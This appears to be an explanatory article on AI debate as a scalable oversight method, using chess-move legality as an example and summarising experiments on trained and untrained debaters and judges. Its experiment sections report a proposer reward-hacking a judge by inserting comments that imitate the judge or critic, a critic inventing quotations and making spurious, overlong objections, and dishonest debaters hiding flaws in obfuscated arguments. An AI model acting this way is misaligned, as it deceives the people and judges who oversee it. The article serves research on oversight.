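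If both debaters play perfectly and have enough rounds, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Two strong players can debate who is winning by playing the game out, and a novice can judge the debate by checking the rules and counting the score.

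Debate could also help with replaying a long game. Irving and colleagues describe a way to debate any process that runs in fixed steps, and their method also applies to chess. Suppose the proposer states the position after 64 half-moves and the critic says it is wrong. The proposer then states the position after 32, and the critic says whether the mistake comes before or after that point. After six halvings, the two disagree about the effect of a single half-move, which the judge can check on a small board diagram.

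Debate works only if the judge can see the fact in dispute. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, a judge who can't look at e5 has only the two models' conflicting claims to go on.

### Why the critic objects every time

The simplest way to reward the debaters is by the judge's verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) does this in debates about mathematics problems. The judge votes eight times on each answer. The proposer's reward is its share of the votes, *r*, and the critic's is 1 − *r*.

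In a constructed chess example, 95% of the proposed moves are legal, and the critic scores 1 if the judge says "illegal" and 0 otherwise. The critic does better by objecting whenever the judge is more likely to say "illegal" after an objection than after a concession. A judge will hardly ever reject a move that both sides call legal, so even a small chance of success makes an objection worthwhile.

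This holds for legal and illegal moves alike, so training pushes the critic to object every time. Telling it to concede when the move is legal doesn't change its reward. The critic trained by Kenton and colleagues came to concede only rarely, even when its prompt asked it to confirm correct solutions.

A critic that always objects does no harm if the judge can check the objections. In the example, the judge looked at a5, found no queen and accepted the king's move. According to a blog post about the same experiments, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so they mostly don't mind how the critic behaves as long as the proposer learns to answer correctly.

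The trouble starts when the judge can't check. An unchecked objection is evidence only if the critic objects more often to illegal moves than to legal ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds of illegality after an objection = odds before × (rate of objections to illegal moves / rate of objections to legal moves)

The odds before the objection are 5 to 95, and they stay there if the critic always objects, because both rates are then 100%. The wording of the objection might still reveal whether it is true, but the critic is rewarded as much for a convincing false objection as for a convincing true one, so it has an incentive to make them look the same.

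If it succeeds, the judge's most accurate policy is to answer "legal" every time. The judge is then right about 95% of the moves but catches none of the illegal ones. The proposer earns 1 and the critic earns 0 whatever they write, so neither model has anything to learn from.

Once the debate reaches this state, none of the three can improve it alone. The judge dismisses even a better objection. If it began to accept objections, it would reject 19 legal moves for every illegal one. Game theorists call this kind of outcome a babbling equilibrium.

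The proposer no longer loses anything by playing illegal moves. Illegal moves could grow from 5% to 40% of the total, and "legal" would still be right more often than "illegal". A judge that responds only to its own accuracy would gain nothing by changing its verdict until more than half of the moves were illegal.

### A judge who believes every objection

The debate fails in the opposite way when the judge accepts every objection. The critic then wins every debate and the proposer earns 0 whether or not its move is legal, so again neither model learns anything about the rules.

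The next table compares three judges over 1,000 constructed moves, 50 of them illegal. The critic objects to every move and names the real problem for 45 of the 50 illegal moves.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Illegal moves caught | Legal moves rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores objections | 950 | 0 | 0 |
| Believes every objection | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| Checks every objection | 995 | 45 | 0 |

Accuracy makes the judge who ignores objections (95%) look nearly as good as the judge who checks them (99.5%). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports macro-F1 instead of accuracy for this reason. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "legal" and "illegal". The F1 score for "illegal", for example, combines the share of the judge's "illegal" verdicts that are right with the share of illegal moves that the judge catches. The judge who ignores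 objections scores 0.97 for "legal" and 0 for "illegal", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.49. The judge who checks them has a macro-F1 of 0.97.

Elasky and colleagues also distinguish between judges who treat an objection as a claim to verify and those who treat it as testimony. The first two judges in the table treat it as testimony and differ only in whether they believe it.

A real judge may fall somewhere in between and believe objections that are long or emphatic. The critic's reward then varies with the style of its objections, and training teaches it to write in that style until it wins nearly every debate. Kenton and colleagues put a word limit on critiques for this reason.

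### Requiring a witness

The most direct remedy is to accept an objection only if it names something that the judge or a program can check. *RLAC* (2025) applies this to free-form writing. A critic picks out one claim in a text that it judges to be probably wrong, and an external validator checks the claim. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the text gets 0. If the claim is correct, the rewards are reversed.

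In chess, the critic would have to name the attacking piece and its square. It might still object to every move, but false objections would fail, so the rewards would depend on the board again.

Verification has to cover the whole witness. A rook may stand on e8 but be irrelevant because a pawn on e5 blocks it. Either the judge must follow the entire line or the proposer must get a chance to point out the pawn. The witness also isn't always on the board. For example, only the game record may show that White has lost the right to castle.

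A witness requirement prevents false alarms but lets some violations through. If the critic can't find the attacker, the illegal move stands, even if the critic has good reason to suspect it. Missed violations are likely when the same model plays both roles, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, because the two then share many errors.

### Changing the cases and the sides

Because 95% of the moves are legal, a judge that always says "legal" is 95% accurate. If a rules engine selects the training cases so that half of the moves are illegal, the same judge is right half the time. The illegal moves have to be plausible, such as moving a knight that is pinned to its king. Otherwise the judge can learn to recognise absurd moves without using the debate.

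Using equal numbers of legal and illegal moves removes the reward for always giving the same verdict, but the critic still gains nothing by conceding. If the critic objects to every move and the judge can't check the objections, the judge is right 50% of the time whatever verdict it gives.

Training on balanced cases also makes the judge too confident in its rejections in real games, unless someone tells it how rare illegal moves are. The example checker from earlier is right in 89% of its rejections on balanced cases, but in only about 30% when 5% of the moves are illegal.

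Another remedy is to toss a coin before each debate to decide which model argues "legal". Each model then has to learn to argue both verdicts, and a judge can't simply favour one model. But if the judge always answers "legal", each model wins half of its debates by luck, regardless of the arguments.

Assigning sides also forces one model to defend a falsehood in every debate. To avoid this, Irving and colleagues let each model choose its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so training doesn't require either to deceive the judge.

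Speaking first or last can also be an advantage. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters could speak simultaneously, or hold a second debate with the order reversed, although a second debate would give the judge twice as much to read. They also suggest a points bonus for the disadvantaged side, like the 6.5 points the second player receives in Go.

### Checking some debates with a rules engine

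A rules engine can deter false objections from the critic without checking every debate. Suppose the judge accepts every objection, but the engine checks a randomly chosen fraction *q* of the debates and penalizes the critic by *F* for each false one. By the same calculation as for cheating in self-play, false objections lower the critic's expected reward when *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *F*). With a penalty of 9, the engine has to check more than one debate in ten.

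The checks also measure how often the judge is wrong. But illegal moves are rare, so 1,000 random checks would include only about 50 of them, enough for a rough estimate at best of how often the judge misses one.

A debate, like a learned rule checker, makes more sense where each exact check takes a lot of work, for example when a mathematician has to read a proof.

### A right to stay silent

Fines work best if the critic can avoid them by saying nothing. Suppose it earns 1 for a correct objection, loses *c* for a false alarm and gets 0 for silence. If it thinks the move is illegal with probability *p*, an objection earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *c* on average. This is positive only when

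*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

A small fine, *c*, is enough to stop a critic from objecting to every move. If the critic's only information about a move is that 5% of all moves are illegal, it will not object when *c* is above 1/19, or about 0.05.

Larger fines make the critic more cautious. In a constructed set of 1,000 moves, the critic gives 40 moves a 90% chance each of being illegal, and 36 of them are. It gives another 40 a 30% chance each, and 12 are illegal. It rates the remaining 920 as almost certainly legal, but 2 are illegal.

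| Fine *c* | Objects when *p* is above | Illegal moves reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 950 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 48 | 32 |
| 1 | 50% | 36 | 4 |
| 19 | 95% | 0 | 0 |

The right fine depends on which error is worse. If a false alarm only makes the proposer pick another move, a fine of 0.25 may be reasonable. If a false alarm ends the game, the fine should be higher. With a fine of 19, the critic never objects, so the debate is one-sided again.

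These payoffs assume that someone knows whether an objection is correct. If the judge's verdict decides instead, *p* becomes the probability that the judge will agree. The critic will then object every time if the judge accepts every objection, since no penalty is ever applied, and will never object if the judge rejects them all. Giving the critic the option to stay silent therefore also requires checkable witnesses or occasional verification by the rules engine.

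A critic that stays silent can also lose its skill at finding errors. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to point out flaws, and become easy to deceive when one of them starts lying again. In chess, a critic gets little practice when the proposer makes only one illegal move in 400. Mixing in opponents from earlier in training or deliberately adding illegal moves may prevent this.

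### When nobody can find the flaw

In the debates so far, a critic that could detect an illegal move could also show why it was illegal. This is realistic for a single chess move because there are few places to look for the mistake. With longer arguments, a critic may detect that the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano report this problem in *Debate update* and call it the obfuscated arguments problem. When people debated physics questions before a human judge, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

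Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick some number *X* and argue as follows:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. It has no prime factor above *X*.
3. Therefore, it has no prime factors.

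The honest debater knows that step 1 or step 2 is false. But to say which one, it would need to know where the factors lie, and anyone who could reliably answer such questions could factor the number. If the dishonest debater splits each range again, the honest one faces the same problem with smaller ranges.

Barnes and Christiano think that a judge could see through this trick, because factoring is so clearly harder than testing whether a number is prime. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart from honest ones. An honest argument can also be long, and one wrong step could ruin it too, so pointing out that a mistake might be hidden somewhere is not enough to refute an argument.

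Suppose a constructed argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge that checks 50 steps at random will find the mistake only 5% of the time. Otherwise, the argument looks the same to the judge as a correct one. So even with an honest critic that does its best, the judge is again left with two fixed verdicts. It can accept every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, which lets false arguments win, or reject them all, which makes correct arguments lose.

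Barnes and Christiano had fixed several other problems with the rules of debate, including one with probabilities. If a statement has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater claims 99.99%, that debater looks better whenever the statement turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. They solved this by scoring the stated probabilities with a rule that heavily penalizes confident errors, so the honest estimate scores higher on average. This helps with exaggeration but does not locate a hidden flaw.

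In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest model can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, and can't save work by examining only the part in dispute.

### Prover-estimator debate

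Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the saving but no longer require the critic to find the flaw. The critic becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
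2. The prover breaks the question into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right.
5. The debate continues with that subclaim in the same way. In the last round, human judgement decides.

If the prover labels a probability *p* "too low", its reward is (outcome − *p*), where the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. If it labels *p* "too high", its reward is (*p* − outcome). The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. In the last round, the outcome is the human verdict. In earlier rounds, the protocol draws the outcome at random from the estimator's probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so the prover can gain on average in those rounds only if the estimator's probabilities are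 inconsistent with each other.

In one constructed argument, all ten subclaims have to be true, but one is false and neither model knows which. In an ordinary debate, the critic would have to guess and would be wrong nine times out of ten. Here, the estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and add that exactly one is false. The conclusion then has a probability of zero, although each subclaim is probably true.

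The prover can't exploit these numbers. If it picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. The prover also loses the small initial reward for agreeing with the estimator's first probability, because the estimator gave the prover's conclusion a probability of zero.

### The stability condition

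A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a correct argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but the estimator again gives each a 90% chance and claims that one is false. Although it is completely wrong about the conclusion, each estimate is only slightly too low, so an honest prover that challenges one gains just 0.1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for arguments that aren't too sensitive to small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are related. The ten-part argument has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each part can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

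A majority is more stable. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each is equally likely to be wrong, each has a 25% chance of error when the majority is overturned, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

The claim that a king is safe is like the ten-part argument. If the proposer divides it into fourteen subclaims, one for each place an attack could come from, then ρ is 14, the highest value possible for fourteen subclaims. Overlooking a single attacking rook reverses the verdict. But a judge or a program can simply check all fourteen subclaims.

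Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention mathematical proofs as another case where the conclusion may depend on every step. They suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. Three of the researchers found an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint and fixed it by restating the stability condition in terms of each subclaim's overall probability.

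### What the guarantee covers

Let *d* be the number of times the debate moves down to a subclaim. If an honest prover knows the answers to all the subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. The protocol makes this possible by multiplying the stakes by ρ each round, so an estimator that gains from a false probability early on will lose more when the error is exposed.

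The other half limits dishonest provers. For every prover, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most

(share of correct answers) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 2, an honest prover earns at least 1/64, or about 0.0156. A prover that answers correctly 80% of the time earns at most 0.0125 plus η. Honesty therefore pays better as long as η is below about 0.003.

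This second half doesn't require stability. If the only available argument is unstable, a prover defending a correct answer may lose, but one defending a false answer still gains nothing. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the result then as no answer rather than a false one. The protocol is still of little use if most important questions have only unstable arguments.

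Computation also limits the number of subclaims per round. In the proof, the estimator's size grows with 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide a long argument into a few parts at a time.

The guarantee concerns average rewards, so the wrong side can still win a particular debate. It also describes an equilibrium in which the estimator responds almost perfectly to the prover. To approach this equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. Buhl and colleagues list the assumption that training reaches such an equilibrium as one that still needs evidence, partly because a model might avoid trying strategies that training would reward.

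They also assume that the human answers in the last round are usually right. If the judge called every final subclaim true, the estimator would learn to always predict "true", and a prover could win with any argument.

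## What experiments with debating models found

No published experiment seems to have trained models to debate whether a chess move is legal. The closest ones train models to debate mathematics problems or questions about a story, or have models with no debate training argue about code, policy and science. This evidence is indirect, but in these experiments training is only one of several reasons that debaters and judges become one-sided.

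### Three advisors at a chessboard

People have debated chess moves in a similar setup. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, an experiment published on the forum LessWrong, a player faced a chess program and got advice from three stronger players. One advisor was honest, and the other two wanted the player to lose. The player knew that some of the advice was deceptive but not which advisors were giving it.

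The player won, but afterwards thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest advisor. On move 21, the honest advisor wanted to put the queen on d5. One of the liars objected that the queen might get trapped there, and the player chose another square. The liar had made up the danger and privately thought d5 was the best move. An engine later showed that the danger was real, so the invented objection may have saved the game. Because honest advice can be wrong and a lie can happen to be true, a judge who can't calculate the moves will struggle to tell honest advisors from liars.

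The organiser later wrote that only two games took place. In the second, a player new to chess lost. The advisors' assigned roles made them one-sided without any training. They also argued about which move was best, which is much harder to settle at the board than whether a move is legal.

### Debates about a hidden story

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used self-play to train models to debate questions about a story, each with two possible answers. Only the debaters could see the whole story. Each debater had to argue for the right answer in half of its debates and for the wrong one in the other half. Judges answered more accurately after the debaters had trained.

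The instructions made each debater argue only one side within a debate, but the even split kept it from always arguing for the same verdict. The debaters also had a large advantage over the judge because the judge couldn't see the story, like a chess judge who can't see the board.

Earlier experiments with human debaters on the same kind of question had mixed results. Short debates in 2022 did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, but a 2023 experiment found an improvement. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the 2023 researchers attributed this to three differences: the judge decided when the debate ended, could not read any of the story, and could ask questions.

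### Training a proposer and a critic on mathematics

The best evidence on training comes from Kenton and colleagues, whose critic learned to object almost every time. The proposer and critic were the same Gemini model, and the judge was a smaller Gemini model that stayed fixed. The problems were similar to those in a difficult American school competition. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

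The proposer first trained without a critic and was rewarded when the judge accepted its answer. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge accepted more and more of its answers. The proposer had learned to add comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all did. The judge's written analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

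So the judge drifted towards accepting everything, although its own settings never changed. Training had changed only the text it read.

With a critic, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point improvement is small. The stability probably matters more, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

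Kenton and colleagues scored the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. By the usual convention, a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0, however often that verdict is right. The judge's score fell steadily during training without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

The critic's habit of objecting came from the reward rather than the instructions, since it behaved the same way whether the prompt told it to attack every solution or to confirm correct ones. Some of its objections identified steps the proposer had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and these rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

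### When the critic won almost every debate

These results depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words for each critique. In preliminary experiments without this limit, the critic's objections grew much longer, and the critic won on almost all the problems. Kenton and colleagues add in their blog post that the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

This is the clearest published example of a one-sided collapse, although the researchers give no detailed figures. During training, the critic learned to exploit the judge's existing bias towards long answers. At 150 words, the critic still sometimes dominated by using bold text and emphatic language, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

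The limit may also leave a critique too little room to explain a subtle mistake. This would matter less in chess, where showing that a move is illegal usually takes few words.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely claim that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. When the proposer was allowed to reply to the critique, accuracy returned almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply.

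The reward had a much more lasting influence than instructions to mislead. When instructed to give wrong answers, the proposer did so at first, but training raised its accuracy to nearly the same peak as with the normal prompt. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a mistake.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the critic on fixed solutions whose correctness they knew. The critic learned to classify these accurately, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. It could thus recognise errors that it had trouble proving to the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or too erratic to learn from.

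A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, used easier mathematics problems and let the models reason less. The proposer's accuracy also rose, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. A rise in the proposer's accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge's verdicts are reliable.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

Training debaters takes a lot of compute, and the results vary from run to run. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) replaces training with best-of-*n* selection, a simpler procedure that generates many answers and keeps the one the judge rates highest. The models stay the same, but the selected answers shift towards those the judge rates highly, as they would in training.

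For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. That took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged from each exchange whether the solution was correct, and the proposer's score was the judge's probability of answering "yes" rather than "no".

Suppose *N* solutions are ranked by score from 1, the lowest, to *N*, the highest. If the procedure draws *n* of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, it selects the solution with rank *r* with probability

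(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and about an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The same method can strengthen the critic by selecting the critiques that most lower the proposer's score.

The main tests used 28 questions: programming problems, puzzles that require working out a rule for transforming grids of coloured squares, and formal proofs. A program could check the answers, as it can check whether a chess move is legal. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved sometimes, but no more than 60% of the time.

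### How a higher win rate can mean lower accuracy

In a hypothetical example, a model proposes 50 moves in one chess position, of which 45 are legal. The other five capture a queen with a pinned knight. The judge overlooks the pin and gives those five a score of 0.9 and the legal moves 0.6, so selecting the highest-scoring move would pick an illegal one.

A randomly chosen proposal is legal 90% of the time and gets an average score of 0.63 from the judge. If the procedure draws ten proposals and keeps the highest-scoring one, the average score rises to about 0.80, but the chosen move is legal only if all ten proposals are legal, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

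Now a critic points out that a rook pins the knight, and the judge lowers the score of the illegal moves to 0.2. The procedure then selects a legal move almost every time. The average score drops from 0.80 to 0.60, even though the proposer has become much more reliable.

Arcadia Alignment found that in the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised the accuracy, and it also helped with the formal proofs. In the grid puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, so relying on a weak judge does not always reduce accuracy.

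Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further in programming and the grid puzzles but reduced it in the proofs. The researchers also tested whether the debates helped only because they contained more text, by giving the proposer a similar amount of extra reasoning instead. Debate still did better in programming and the puzzles, but extra reasoning did better in the proofs.

### Why a stronger critic made little difference

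Selecting the harshest critiques had no clear effect on the proposer's accuracy. Nearly all the benefit came from an ordinary critic following its prompt. The pattern was the same with other debaters and judges, and in a test on 30 randomly selected questions that Sonnet sometimes solved.

The chess example suggests one reason. A stronger critic adds nothing if an ordinary critic notices the rook, and choosing the harshest objection doesn't help if no critic can find it. Selection should matter most when a critic finds the flaw only some of the time. In programming, a stronger critic helped on five questions where it could just about calculate a counterexample, but it made the result worse on a question where no critique contained a counterexample.

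The experiment was also too small to detect minor improvements. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might become useful only after the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary critic's weaknesses.

This could explain an apparent conflict with Kenton and colleagues. In their preliminary experiments, critics that did not train alongside the proposer worked no better than having no critic, so they concluded that training the two together is essential. Best-of-*n* selection can only choose among answers the model already produces, while training can teach the model new tactics, such as imitating the judge. An ordinary critic may therefore be enough when the proposer is optimized by best-of-*n* selection, but not when it is trained.

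One published example also shows that an objection can win without being sound. The problem was to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposed solution used the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), which gives 6 for two arms of length 1.

One critique also gave 6 for that case and so found no error. The judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. Another critique gave 4 and rejected the formula, and the proposer's score fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the correct number is 5, so both the formula and the critique's calculation were wrong. The first step reaches one end, the next returns to the centre, and reaching the other end takes three more steps on average. The judge could answer only "yes" or "no" and had no room to work through the case.

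The critic in this study was one-sided because its instructions forbade it to concede. The rebuttal prompt had the same rule for the proposer. Neither model had been trained for debate, so their refusal to concede is not evidence that debate naturally leads to one-sided arguments.

The debaters also had their private reasoning turned off, so the critic often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before it found a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust it. A chess critic could lose the judge's trust in the same way if it reported a check from a non-existent queen before it named the real attacker.

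### Both debaters expect to win

Debaters can also be biased in judging their own arguments. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten language models debate six policy questions in three rounds. After writing each speech, a model estimated its chance of winning, and in most debates its opponent couldn't see the estimate. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to about 100%.

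The next table shows the average estimates, and how often both sides finished with an estimate above 75%.

| Opponent and instructions | After the opening | After the last speech | Both above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with the chance of winning stated as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| A copy, with both estimates visible | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

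The models wrote their opening speeches before seeing their opponents' arguments. Their confidence in winning then rose as they read the opposing case, even when they were told the opponent was a copy of the same model. Telling them their chance of winning was 50% corrected their opening estimates but did not entirely prevent the rise.

The instructions assigned each model a side, but the overconfidence came from the models, which had no special training in debate. People show a similar bias. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters who gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average, although their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

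Overconfidence would weaken a system that penalizes critics for false alarms. Suppose a correct objection gains a chess critic 1 point and a false one loses it 3. If the critic gives each objection an 83% chance of being correct, its estimated average gain is 0.83 − 0.17 × 3 = 0.32 points, so it objects. If only half its objections are correct, however, it loses an average of 1 point per objection. Training on the results might correct this, but a critic that is only told about the penalties in its prompt could keep objecting.

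However, the policy questions had no correct answer, and the models estimated whether they would win rather than whether their claims were true. A model might be more realistic about whether there is a rook on e8, because it can check that directly.

### Arguing against one's own belief

Assigning sides can force a model to defend a position it would otherwise reject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested how this affects its arguments. They used moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and treated a model's consistent answer to a question as its belief. They asked each question five times and in different wordings, and dropped any that a model answered inconsistently, which left 145 of the 300.

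Before each turn-based debate, one model read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with its belief, and then chose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the side the described judge would probably favour. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective, so only the description influenced the choice.

Letting debaters choose their side could therefore create a different kind of one-sidedness. If a chess debater had evidence that its judge rarely rejected moves, it might argue "legal" every time. None of these models had been trained for debate, and training that rewarded winning would probably strengthen this tendency.

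The models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs, which partly supports the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it preferred the ones against that model's belief, particularly for clarity and relevance. Ratings of how good an argument looks may therefore poorly predict whether it will persuade a judge or whether the model believes its conclusion.

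When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured whichever one spoke second, whatever the debaters believed. In a debate over legality, the critic speaks after the proposer, so this bias would produce too many "illegal" verdicts unless the proposer could reply.

### Human judges and model judges

How much a debate helps may also depend on whether the judge is a person or a model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge chose the claim that seemed correct, once before reading the debate and again afterward.

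| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The only statistically significant changes were the improvements for people and GPT-5.2 and the drop for Gemma, a small open model. People did not improve when a single model argued for one of the two claims and answered their questions, so the opposing argument seems to have helped.

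The title suggests a sharper contrast than the figures show. The researchers selected the human participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic, which left them plenty of room to improve. Most of the models already gave the right answer before the debate. Even after the debate, people were less accurate than every model in the table except Gemma.

The researchers also tried to give model judges false beliefs through their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the correct claim 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. With true beliefs in its instructions, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%, so in both cases the debate moved it further towards the claim its instructions favoured. Debate did more to correct Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with false beliefs. The judges' bias in these tests came from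 their instructions, and the debate usually failed to overcome it.

The debaters were also one-sided by design. Each had to keep its arguments consistent with the general view behind its assigned claim. The researchers added this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise move towards a shared position and express it in different words. The researchers did not train any model on the debates in this study.

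Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results with model judges. In their experiments, which also involved no training, debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The gap between the critic's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them did not predict whether debate would help.

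*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports improvements for several pairs of a strong debater and a somewhat weaker judge, including Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash.

### Talking until everyone agrees

Some systems have models discuss a question cooperatively to try to reach a better answer. Because no model has to defend an assigned side, the models may agree too easily. Carro and colleagues observed this when several model judges discussed a debate they had all read.

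In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25.1% of the time, while judges in the majority changed theirs 8.2% of the time. When the instructions required the panel to agree, the rates were 53.8% for the lone judge and 5.1% for judges in the majority. Without that requirement, the pressure to conform came mostly from the models themselves, and the requirement added to it. Training played no part in either case.

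Agreement did not reliably lead to the truth. Judges in the minority whose instructions contained the true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to the correct answer only 17.7% of the time. Requiring agreement lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. If three copies of a model reviewed the pinned knight's move and only one noticed the rook, all three could therefore accept the move after discussing it.

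In panels of seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges came from several model families, but slightly lowered it when all seven were copies of the same model. The mixed panels also had more varied personas in their prompts, so the different models may not account for the whole improvement.
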